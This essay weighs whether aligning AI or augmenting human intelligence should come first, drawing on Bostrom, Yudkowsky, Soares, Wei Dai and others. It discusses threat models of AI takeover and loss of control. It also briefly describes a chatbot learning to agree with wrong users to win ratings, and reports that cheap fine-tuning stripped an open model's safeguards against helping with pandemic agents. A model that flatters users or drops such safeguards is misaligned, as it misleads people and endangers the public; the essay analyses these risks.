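# Aligning AI or Augmenting Human Intelligence: Which Should Come First?

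## What is being compared, and how did the question arise?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people value or intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Cognitive augmentation is the effort to improve people's own ability to think, by biological, technical or educational means. For most of their history, few people saw any need to choose between the two. The choice matters to those who expect AI to surpass human ability and fear that it would be catastrophic if unaligned. Some of them want to work directly on aligned AI, a position known as AI-first. Others want to make people smarter before anyone builds AI that capable, a position called augmentation-first, or "IA first" (for "intelligence amplification") in older texts.

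### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind that thinks far better than humans do in almost every field they care about, according to Wikipedia's entry *Nick Bostrom*. A sufficiently altered human would qualify, not only a machine.

Fear of existential risk underlies the debate. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential disaster, for example if people lived permanently as the wards of indifferent machines.

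Alignment includes small, everyday problems. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give helpful answers, and trains it to earn high ratings from its users. People tend to like being agreed with, so the chatbot may learn to agree with users who are wrong. An engineer who changes the training so that the chatbot corrects these users is doing alignment work. The hard version of the problem is aligning systems whose answers no engineer can check.

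Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, illustrated augmentation with a machine that did not yet exist, an electric typewriter with a pen-like attachment that could copy passages out of old drafts. A writer could use it to write down thoughts in any order and quickly rearrange them afterwards. Engelbart expected that once rearranging text was easy, the writer could handle more complicated trains of thought and would change other working habits to take advantage of this. Anyone who cuts and pastes on a computer now works this way.

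People who want augmentation to come before superintelligence hope for much larger gains than a word processor gives a writer. Strong augmentation would turn average ability into genius, or genius into something beyond any living person. The candidate methods include choosing or editing the genomes of future children, drugs or surgery for adults, devices that connect brains to computers, and whole brain emulation (often called "uploading"), which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Advocates care about more than IQ, a test score with an average of 100. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, the post announcing a 2026 funding round, also counts wisdom, empathy and sanity among the abilities worth raising.

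### Three plans under one name

Arguments about augmentation easily go astray, because people who praise it may have any of three plans in mind.

Some people want to enhance human intelligence instead of building AGI, at least for now. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, has proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described the proposal in a footnote to the institute's January 2024 strategy update. Part of the appeal is that regulators would struggle to tell when AGI had become safe to build, whereas success at enhancing people is much easier to recognise. Enhanced people could also supply many of the near-term benefits that others expect from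 AGI. Soares sees this as a temporary substitute, since he would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

The next footnote describes a different plan. It reports that Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky both believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think people should first enhance themselves, and the smarter people who result should then work out how to align AI. This plan aims for superintelligence from the start and uses augmentation to make it safe.

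Augmentation can also come last, with aligned AI providing it. Yudkowsky leaned toward this order in 2008, when he wrote that, because altering human minds poses safety problems, he would have to ask seriously whether "Friendly AI", his name for aligned AI, ought to precede intelligence enhancement. Others have given AI the same role without calling it aligned. For example, one participant in a 2011 forum discussion expected a powerful mathematical AI with no goals of its own to design the machinery for uploading.

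Each plan depends on different facts. Smarter humans can replace AGI only if they provide enough of what people want from it and nobody builds it in the meantime. To help solve alignment, they must be able to tell a correct solution from one that only looks correct, and they must have grown up or finished treatment before superintelligence arrives, but they don't need to match it at anything. If aligned AI is to provide the augmentation, augmentation research can wait, but augmentation then can't help solve alignment. Evidence that strong augmentation is forty years away would seriously weaken the plan to use it for alignment, unless AI can be delayed, but would barely affect the plan to have AI provide it.

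### Amplifying the intellect, 1962 to 2009

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from the premise that humanity's problems were growing more complex faster than its population or output was growing. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* dates his full report to 1962 and the shorter published version to 1963. By augmenting the intellect, he meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, including faster or better ones and solutions where there had been none. He sorted the means into artifacts, language, methodology and training. He proposed to study the trained person together with all of these as a single system, so he was not choosing between people and machines.

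Engelbart pointed out that, by this definition, anyone who gets along in a modern society is already considerably augmented. The definition covers a filing system as well as a computer, and it does not single out changing the brain itself, which is what most later advocates of augmenting humans first have wanted to do.

Concern about machines more intelligent than their makers was developing separately. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than itself. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition is what is now called the alignment problem.

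*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought the two subjects together. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He predicted that we would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he listed four ways it might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together do the same. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

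Vinge called the routes that build on people Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were very likely "a much easier road" than AI alone, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He suggested modest projects, such as tournaments open to teams of one human and one chess program, and thought a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. He did not want AI research to lose attention or money.

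Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was the safer path, but he admitted that he had not. He was sure of little more than that it might give humanity more options. One early reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person. He also doubted that prohibition would help, because a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. People who now want a halt, meaning an enforced stop to developing more capable general AI, have to answer that objection.

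By 2009 the question had widened to whether smarter people would protect humanity from disaster in general. That summer, the futurist Jamais Cascio argued in *The Atlantic* that people could meet the century's dangers by using software and drugs to become more intelligent. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had warned a year earlier that cognitive enhancement would also give more people the means of mass killing, and that moral improvement was more urgent. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) observed that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect, and called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor. None of these works settled what to do about AI in particular, or in which order.

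### MIRI chooses AI, and Wei Dai objects

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed at the time that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but came to think this completely wrong once he looked into what it would take to make an AI benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early product of that inquiry, aimed to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. By its own account, MIRI had turned to the alignment problem by about 2003.

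Yudkowsky explained in a 2008 book chapter why he worked on AI and not on augmenting people. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else did, but he doubted whether they would arrive in time. He suggested that building AI may be easier than augmenting people, as building an aircraft may be easier than enlarging a bird. He claimed no great confidence in this, and said he "may switch jobs" if some technique for augmenting people proved easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

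Three years later the computer engineer Wei Dai (2011) argued for the opposite order in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered. He assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one friendly superintelligence, whether built from scratch or made by improving human minds. The choice of route would then depend on how hard it is to build one from scratch. If that took ten people with an IQ of 200, ordinary researchers would have little reason to try. He felt that present-day humans had a low chance of success even with unlimited money, and a high chance of building something unfriendly by accident.

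Wei Dai's alternative was to produce more geniuses (people with an IQ of 180 or above) through cloning or embryo selection. He would try to delay all significant AI efforts until those children had grown up to be researchers. He also mentioned drugs, surgery and brain emulation. MIRI's founders would recommend a similar combination of augmentation and deliberate delay of AI more than a decade later.

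The discussion under the post shows that others shared his view. Justin Shovelain, another member of the circle, had privately circulated a paper arguing for "IA first", and told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai was surprised at how few people were defending AI-first in public. Those who did defend it in the replies mostly argued about timing. One commenter argued that if people were already clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, economic and political pressure would get it built within a few decades, and smarter humans would probably come too late.

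In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, doubted that alignment required people cleverer than those already available. That year the institute concentrated on what it called Agent Foundations, theoretical research on how an idealised reasoning system would behave. Bostrom examined the merits of enhancing people before building machines in his 2014 book on superintelligence, but MIRI continued to work directly on AI.

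### What changed the minds of Yudkowsky and Soares

The first setback was the failure of their own research. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new alignment projects that needed more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares announced that the push had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The two had also come to believe that researchers elsewhere were mostly working on topics that did not address the real difficulty.

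AI then advanced faster than some at the institute had expected. In his 2024 update, Bourgon named the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a reason for further pessimism. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Shorter timelines left less hope of solving alignment before AGI arrived.

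The other surprise of 2023, a welcome one, was the attention that AI risk received. In March Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. His article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. That year the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI, which had until recently placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, now placed more hope in an agreement.

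Augmentation entered the debate as a purpose for a moratorium. In an interview the day after the *TIME* article appeared, Yudkowsky said that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve alignment. He hoped for human intelligence enhancement, and said a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on that. He also called it a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt, and doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up. He mentioned other attempts of this kind, including brain emulation and even neurofeedback, in which a person learns to control brain activity by watching a live reading of it.

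The January 2024 update stated this view in its footnote about leaving alignment to smarter people. The footnote gave uploading as its example of enhancement and attributed the belief to Soares and Yudkowsky, noting that others at MIRI had different levels of hope for alignment research. Some of their colleagues disagreed with the new direction. Lisa Thiergart, for example, said in the same document that she would keep a substantial focus on research, especially technical work that could support regulation.

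Almost none of this history concerns biology, and the update reports no advance in enhancing people. Yudkowsky and Soares came to favor augmentation more chiefly because they had lost hope of aligning AI directly, and because a halt long enough for augmentation to matter had become slightly less unthinkable. Their change of mind is therefore good evidence of how hard two experienced researchers think alignment is, but it does little to show that strong augmentation will work. Wei Dai suspects that MIRI is now overconfident about how difficult alignment is. As he remembers it, his main disagreement with the institute in 2011 was that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly.

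The public position hardened after that. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) declared that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book's main claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

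The authors explain the role of augmentation in the book's online supplement, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*. By then they had talked to several biotechnology researchers who saw promising near-term approaches, and the emphasis had moved from uploading towards biology. Their claims are more guarded than the 2023 interview might suggest. They call augmentation the most promising of many possible courses after a shutdown, but say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They are firm that the shutdown has to come first, because augmented researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies building unaligned systems.

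### Who holds which position in 2026

The companies that build the most capable systems are on the AI-first side in practice, since they try to align their models while developing them. Many of their researchers also hope to give AI a growing share of the alignment work, which is called automated alignment research. AI-first has defenders outside the companies too. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update thought that unenhanced people might solve the problem within ten years, because perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to it.

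Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier AI development first, then augment human intelligence, then build aligned superintelligence. MIRI itself is committed only to the first step. In its summary of its priorities, it ranks policy, communications and governance research above technical alignment, and does not mention augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that people who dislike human enhancement join them in stopping frontier AI now and argue about the other steps afterwards.

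A smaller group wants work on augmentation to go ahead without waiting for a halt. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who was already working on human intelligence amplification, describes taking its value for granted until several people asked whether more clever people would simply build dangerous AI sooner. The 2026 funding round is part of this effort. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MIRI's update, one commenter argued that a field of uploading researchers should exist before a halt begins, since the halt might be short or fragile. The commenter still ranked a moratorium above uploading, and uploading above superintelligence built by machine learning. Someone else replied that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years.

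Some people want neither. In that same discussion, one participant recommended accepting human limits and letting the technology stagnate. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* is more hostile, and treats Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings as cover for an old wish to breed a superior race. It also says the two want controllable superintelligence as soon as possible and leave this out of their book. The claim that they want it has some basis, since MIRI has said repeatedly that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. "As soon as possible" is harder to reconcile with a plan that sets aside decades for other people, not yet augmented and perhaps not yet born, to do the work.

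## Why make aligned AI the central task?

Most of the AI-first case comes from two works. One is Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), the chapter in which he explained his choice of career. The other is Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Yudkowsky has since come to favour a halt, and Bostrom thought that smarter people would probably help too, so neither is a pure representative of the position. Their arguments fit together as four premises:

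1. Machines can become far more intelligent than any biological brain.
2. Augmented people could not keep pace with an unaligned superintelligence.
3. Augmentation postpones the alignment problem without removing it, because somebody will eventually build superintelligence.
4. An aligned superintelligence would reduce the other great risks and could make augmentation safe, while augmented people could not do the same for AI.

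Anyone who accepts all four has good reason to work on alignment directly and leave augmentation for afterwards.

### 1. Machines have a higher ceiling

Bostrom first compares the hardware of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, and optical links carry them at the speed of light. Slow signals limit the useful size of a brain. For any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. People can also hold only four or five items in working memory at once, and their skulls leave no room for more neurons, whereas a computer can be large enough to fill a warehouse.

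Software has other advantages. Programmers can change one part of a program, see what happens, and change it back. They can copy a trained program onto every machine they own, whereas a new human brain starts out helpless and knows nothing its parents learned. A billion copies of a program could pool what each had learned in the past hour. If the copies all had the same goal, they would also avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations.

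Bostrom imagines a mind exactly like a human one but ten thousand times faster, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe human intelligence as "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side", meaning that physics allows intelligence far greater than ours.

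The hardware figures are not in serious doubt, but fast hardware is not the same as intelligence. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. Bostrom therefore treats the quality of thinking separately from its speed, though he admits the idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind much better than the best human ones. He argues that fairly small differences between human and ape brains had enormous consequences, and that machine designers can make much larger changes.

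He also thinks biological intelligence could go quite high. He calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since our ancestors got there first and had no time to become better suited to it. He expects that mature genetic technology could produce people who are, on average, smarter than anyone who has yet lived, which he counts as a weak form of superintelligence. The first premise is therefore compatible with strong augmentation.

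Whole brain emulation complicates the comparison further. An uploaded person would run on electronics and could be fast, copyable and editable, so the gap Bostrom describes is between biological and electronic hardware rather than between humans and AI.

Yudkowsky argued that uploading would come too late. A faithful simulation has to reproduce every quirk of biology that affects thought, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself uses. For some years before anyone could scan a whole brain in enough detail, researchers would be learning from very detailed images of working neural circuits. To make the uploaded person smarter, they would also have to understand how the brain's functions produce intelligence. He argued that people with that much computing power and knowledge would already have been able to build an AI. Events so far fit his argument. Companies have built very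 capable AI systems without first working out how the brain thinks, and nobody has uploaded a human being.

A high ceiling on machine intelligence explains why an unaligned machine could be so dangerous. It is not evidence about who is best placed to align one, because the people doing that work will be dealing with systems still well below the ceiling. Bostrom suspects that the human cortex is poorly suited to philosophy, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If alignment depends on philosophical problems, his suspicion is a reason to want better philosophers first.

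### 2. Augmented people could not keep pace

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It compares augmenting humans to building cyborg horses with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T appeared. It grants that a cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car, but argues that nobody would manage to build one before racing cars existed, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

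AI engineers can design a mind from scratch, while someone augmenting human intelligence has to work with a brain that evolution built for other purposes, and often has to wait for a child to grow up. The difference is like that between designing a car, which can have wheels, and improving a horse within the limits of its lungs, bones and temper. Brain-computer links do not obviously avoid this problem. If an implant let a person run ten computers by thought, an AI might run a million computers ten thousand times faster.

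Bostrom's analysis of brain-computer links suggests that as people improved a combined brain and computer, most of its intelligence would eventually be in the computer. Its owner would then depend on the computer having the right goals, so the alignment problem would remain.

The horse comparison is only an analogy, but the conclusion seems right. It counts against the hope that people with implants could live as equals alongside unaligned superintelligence, and against any plan to augment people while AI development continues at full speed.

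This argument has little force against people who want augmentation for the sake of alignment. Horses competed with cars for the same job, but augmented researchers would be designing the AI, and they would not have to match its abilities to align it. They would have to finish before somebody else builds an unaligned one, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt first. If Anyone Builds It accepts that augmented people could never match a superintelligence and still recommends augmenting them, in the hope that they could find a way out. One can therefore fully accept the second premise and still reject AI-first.

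### 3. Somebody will eventually build it

Bostrom calls the general form of this idea the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Augmenting human intelligence first would not change this. Even a world that developed uploading first would face what Bostrom calls a second transition, from uploads to AI, because AI is ultimately the more powerful kind of machine intelligence.

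He does not conclude that steering technology is futile, because development might stop, and even if it continues, it matters who builds a technology, when, and under what conditions. He also finds it odd that when a government proposes to cut research funding, scientists often protest that others will do the work anyway, but they almost never say this when it proposes an increase.

People who take superintelligence seriously in 2026 disagree about how long anyone could hold it off. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached the US vice president. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more firms and countries. MIRI argues for a halt, and its paper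 *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

Most advocates of augmentation-first, including Wei Dai and Soares, accept that the alignment problem will still be there after a delay. They want the delay as time to prepare, much as a student whose exam is postponed by a year can spend that year studying. The third premise is an objection only to those who want enhanced people as a permanent substitute for superintelligence, or who want to give up both.

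Yudkowsky had a better argument for working on alignment in the meantime. Leaving the problem to augmented successors could be fatal if AI proved easier to build than better humans. If AI proved much harder, the successors would arrive in time, and earlier work on alignment would have done no harm. Deliberately neglecting alignment would help only in a small range of cases between these, and in most others it would be useless or harmful. He added that outstanding work in a field takes about ten years of effort, so alignment researchers have to start training long before anyone urgently needs them.

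This argument is a strong reason not to abandon alignment, but it doesn't justify neglecting augmentation. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this. He refused to rely on a plan that fails catastrophically if augmentation takes longer than AI, and added in brackets "Or vice versa". The argument also depends on early alignment work being harmless, which not everyone accepts.

Working on AI directly also appealed because a small group could do it. Yudkowsky distinguished "local" strategies, which one well-funded team can carry out, from "majoritarian" ones, which need most people to cooperate, and from those that need everybody. Speeding up a good technology is usually local, while slowing down a bad one takes a majority and giving it up altogether tends to require everybody. If the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence decides what happens to everyone else, a single team has to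 get alignment right only once. That idea appealed to a tiny institute with little influence in 2008, but it is less appealing now that training the most capable models takes the money and computers of very large companies, because a researcher outside those companies who finds a way to align AI still has to get them to use it.

### 4. Aligned AI would help with everything else

Yudkowsky's chapter ends by considering people who do not age but would still die eventually, because a small yearly chance of a fatal accident adds up. To live a million years, they would have to cut that chance to almost nothing, which he thought no human mind could manage. He saw humanity in the same position. It has survived so far, but it now has hydrogen bombs and laboratories that could make dangerous viruses, and "fairly good" management of each danger will not keep it alive for another million years. Yudkowsky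 therefore regarded smarter-than-human intelligence as both the way out of this dangerous period and probably the greatest danger in it.

He suggested deciding which of two technologies should come first by asking whether each would help people handle the other. His example was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. An aligned AI could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make AI any easier to align. It might even make unaligned AI easier to build, by providing very powerful computers. Other things being equal, he greatly preferred that aligned AI come first.

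Bostrom turned this into an argument about which technology should arrive first. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, because a superintelligence that goes well can manage nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to face both risks without that help, and its chance falls to 90% of 70%, or 63%. So there could be a case for hurrying superintelligence even if it were the most dangerous technology.

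The result changes if augmentation takes the place of nanotechnology, because smarter people might help a great deal with alignment, while nanotechnology doesn't help at all. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2008, when he wrote that success in enhancing human intelligence would make friendly AI easier and would help with other technologies too. Suppose augmentation carries a 5% risk but lowers the risk from AI from 30% to 20%. Humanity's chance of survival is then 95% of 80%, or 76%, compared with 70% if it builds superintelligence straight away.

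The last part of the fourth premise is therefore too strong. Help could go in both directions, though a superintelligence would probably do more for augmentation than augmented people could do for alignment. The rest of Yudkowsky's case is that augmentation may be neither easier nor safer than AI, and that people may be unable to change the order in which the two would naturally arrive.

He worried that augmentation could cause insanity, because evolution did not design the brain for anyone to modify, and a change in the balance of its chemical messengers can be enough to bring on schizophrenia. The further someone moves a mind from its natural design, the greater the danger. He also worried that an augmented person who was both brilliant and malicious might build a self-improving AI. Those who hope an aligned superintelligence would handle these risks better assume that it would be a far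 better neuroscientist than any human. That is reasonable if it really is aligned, but nobody can test it beforehand.

### When waiting makes superintelligence safer

Bostrom saw that his argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous no matter when people build it. If the danger falls with time, the order he preferred may not be the best. In the nanotechnology example, suppose the extra years reduce the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 20%. Humanity then has a 72% chance of surviving both technologies, slightly better than the 70% it gets by hurrying. The two orders give equal odds if waiting reduces the risk to about 22%.

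He thought there were "several quite strong reasons" to expect such a fall over several decades. People had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and had found most of the best ideas for solving it within the previous ten years. More time would probably bring more ideas. It might also bring less war, better cooperation between countries and clearer thinking about distant risks, though he admitted that how much this matters depends on how optimistic one is about such trends.

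Waiting is also risky, because other disasters can happen in the meantime. Bostrom calls such accumulating dangers state risks, and one-off dangers like the launch of a superintelligence step risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a simple model by Binder that compares the two. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows faster, in proportion, than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of going well and other dangers carry a 1% yearly risk of ending civilisation. Waiting one year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to just over 50.5%. Waiting twenty-five years, about long enough for a new generation to grow up and start work, has to raise it to more than 64%. That increase seems modest if the new generation is much better at alignment, but unattainable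 if it is not.

Bostrom's own 2026 calculations favour much shorter delays. He considers only people already alive and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has forty years left without superintelligence, whereas medicine developed with it could give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises average life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, the average is 140 years. He likens the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

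Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, so his models of a delay are more relevant to their plan. When he lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is usually less than ten years, because waiting longer is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. A longer delay can be justified if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extremely high and progress is negligible, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

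Less than ten years is too short to raise a generation of researchers, so these results look bad for augmentation-first. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe the world is in the exceptional case, where risk is very high and there is very little progress. They also expect augmentation to speed up that progress, an effect the calculations leave out. Someone who shares their view of the danger therefore need not be persuaded by the typical result.

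The restriction to people now alive matters at least as much. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, objects to it strongly, and also complains that most of the analysis considers people's well-being and not their preferences. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the question first. Bostrom says he is leaving the other half, which counts all possible future generations, for later work. He also cites an article he wrote in 2003, which showed that from that standpoint even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. His 2014 argument about the order of arrival also took that standpoint. A forty-year wait deprives billions of living people of their chance at a longer life, but does almost no harm to future generations if it makes their existence more likely. The case for hurrying is much weaker for anyone who gives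 those generations much weight.

### Is alignment the wrong goal altogether?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, rejects alignment as the central goal but does not want augmentation to replace it. He thinks people worry too much about machines escaping human control, and that the deeper danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it gives to whoever uses it.

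Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and made enough sarin nerve gas to kill millions. A well-aligned system would refuse to help, but other systems would not. Armies and open-source developers may want systems without the same limits, and people who have a copy of a model can remove its limits. Nielsen mentions work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model for a few hundred dollars made it give far more help with pandemic agents.

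Nielsen asks whether nature contains a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows, but if one exists, machines that greatly speed up science may find it, and the knowledge will be dangerous whether or not those machines are aligned. Alignment research could then make matters worse, because it makes AI products easier to sell and so brings more powerful ones sooner. This challenges Yudkowsky's assumption that early alignment work does no harm. Nielsen would put more effort into institutions, laws and defensive technologies. He thinks augmentation would probably increase the danger too, since smarter people could also find the recipe.

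Chris Leong gave the main reply in favor of aligning AI first in a forum discussion of *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argued that defensive measures like those Nielsen recommends are imperfect, so they "only buy time". In his view, an aligned superintelligence, if one is possible, could provide a stable solution because it could protect people far more reliably than human institutions can. Most plans that rely on weaker AI, or on a more limited kind of alignment, could not provide one.

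Nielsen and Leong are talking about different kinds of aligned AI. Companies mostly want systems that do what customers ask and refuse the worst requests. Building one does not stop another company, or a cult, from running a system that refuses nothing, so here Nielsen's objection is hard to answer. Leong means a superintelligence that cares about human survival and is powerful enough to stop anyone from wiping humanity out. That would answer the objection, but the system would need enormous power over everyone else. One critic replied that it would have to dissolve existing governments, which would resist. Another participant suggested instructing it to preserve institutions and to step in only against existential or nearly existential threats. Even then, governments would have to accept a power they could not overrule on the matters they care about most.

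Leong's reply therefore works only for the most ambitious kind of alignment, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. Leong also undervalues delay. If superintelligence becomes safer to build as people learn more, a law or defence that holds off disaster for twenty years gives alignment researchers twenty more years to work, and children born now time to join them.

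## Why might alignment need smarter people first?

Extra years help only if the people working on alignment can solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment is solvable in principle, but they doubt that anyone alive can solve it. In particular, they fear that researchers no smarter than today's would arrive at a wrong solution, believe in it and build on it.

They argue that an alignment method has to work the first time somebody relies on it for a superintelligence, because a failure could leave nobody alive or free to try again. Researchers must therefore know in advance that their method works. But people at today's level of ability often cannot tell a correct theory from an appealing wrong one until an experiment exposes the mistake, and in this case the experiment might kill them. People a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able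 to tell. They conclude that humanity should first produce such people and then have them work on alignment.

### Why there may be only one attempt

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, calls AGI a "one-shot" problem, but only for people who want a good result. A team that only wants to build AGI can keep trying, since a failed attempt is just a program that isn't very intelligent, but a team that wants an aligned AGI may fail by building a powerful system with the wrong goals. Benson-Tilsen sees a milder form of this problem in politics. The United States has one government at a time, and it changes slowly, so nobody can try a hundred designs for a century each and keep the best. Solving problems like these takes theory and foresight, because trial and error is too slow or too deadly.

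*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that invites biotechnologists and funders to get in touch, describes alignment as far beyond what today's researchers can solve "on the first critical try". The critical try is the first one on a system that could stop people from correcting it. AI companies already try alignment methods on every model they release, but when a method fails on one of these models, they usually retrain it.

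How much the earlier tries help depends on how closely the earlier systems resemble the critical one. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of arguments against human intelligence amplification (HIA), Benson-Tilsen suggests that most of the important problems show up only in actual AGIs, so researchers can learn little about them from experiments on weaker systems. Researchers will also have little time to study the systems in between if AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks. One critic of MIRI's *The Problem* judged an AI takeover about three times less likely if people have three years to work with near-human AGI before it is obviously superintelligent.

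That figure is one person's judgement, but the reasoning behind it is sound. After three years of work on nearly dangerous systems, the first critical attempt would be more like the latest in a long series. Somebody would still have to decide to trust a system that nobody could overrule. The one-attempt premise therefore still holds in a slow transition, but in a weaker form, and the weaker it is, the less researchers have to get right by reasoning alone.

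### Alchemists and Einstein

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy to explain why they distrust present researchers. Nuclear physicists can turn lead into gold by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Alchemists knew far less, but they reliably fooled themselves into feeling close to the secret. Scientists still get attached to their own theories, and some never give them up, however much evidence accumulates against them.

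The example is meant to show that feeling sure of a theory is poor evidence for it, and that people can fail to tell whether they know something, even though the difference between knowing and not knowing is real. This failure usually does little harm. An alchemist who is wrong about gold, for example, wastes some lead and some years, and other people carry on.

But alchemists may not have failed only through bad judgement. Isaac Newton, a very able thinker, spent years on alchemy. He had no theory of the atomic nucleus and no instruments that could have led him to one, and even a somewhat smarter person would be very unlikely to have discovered nuclear physics in the 1680s. A wiser alchemist might have realised that the theory of alchemy was worthless, which would have been some progress, but still could not have made gold. If alignment today is like chemistry in Newton's time, smarter people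 would be better at rejecting false solutions long before they could produce a true one.

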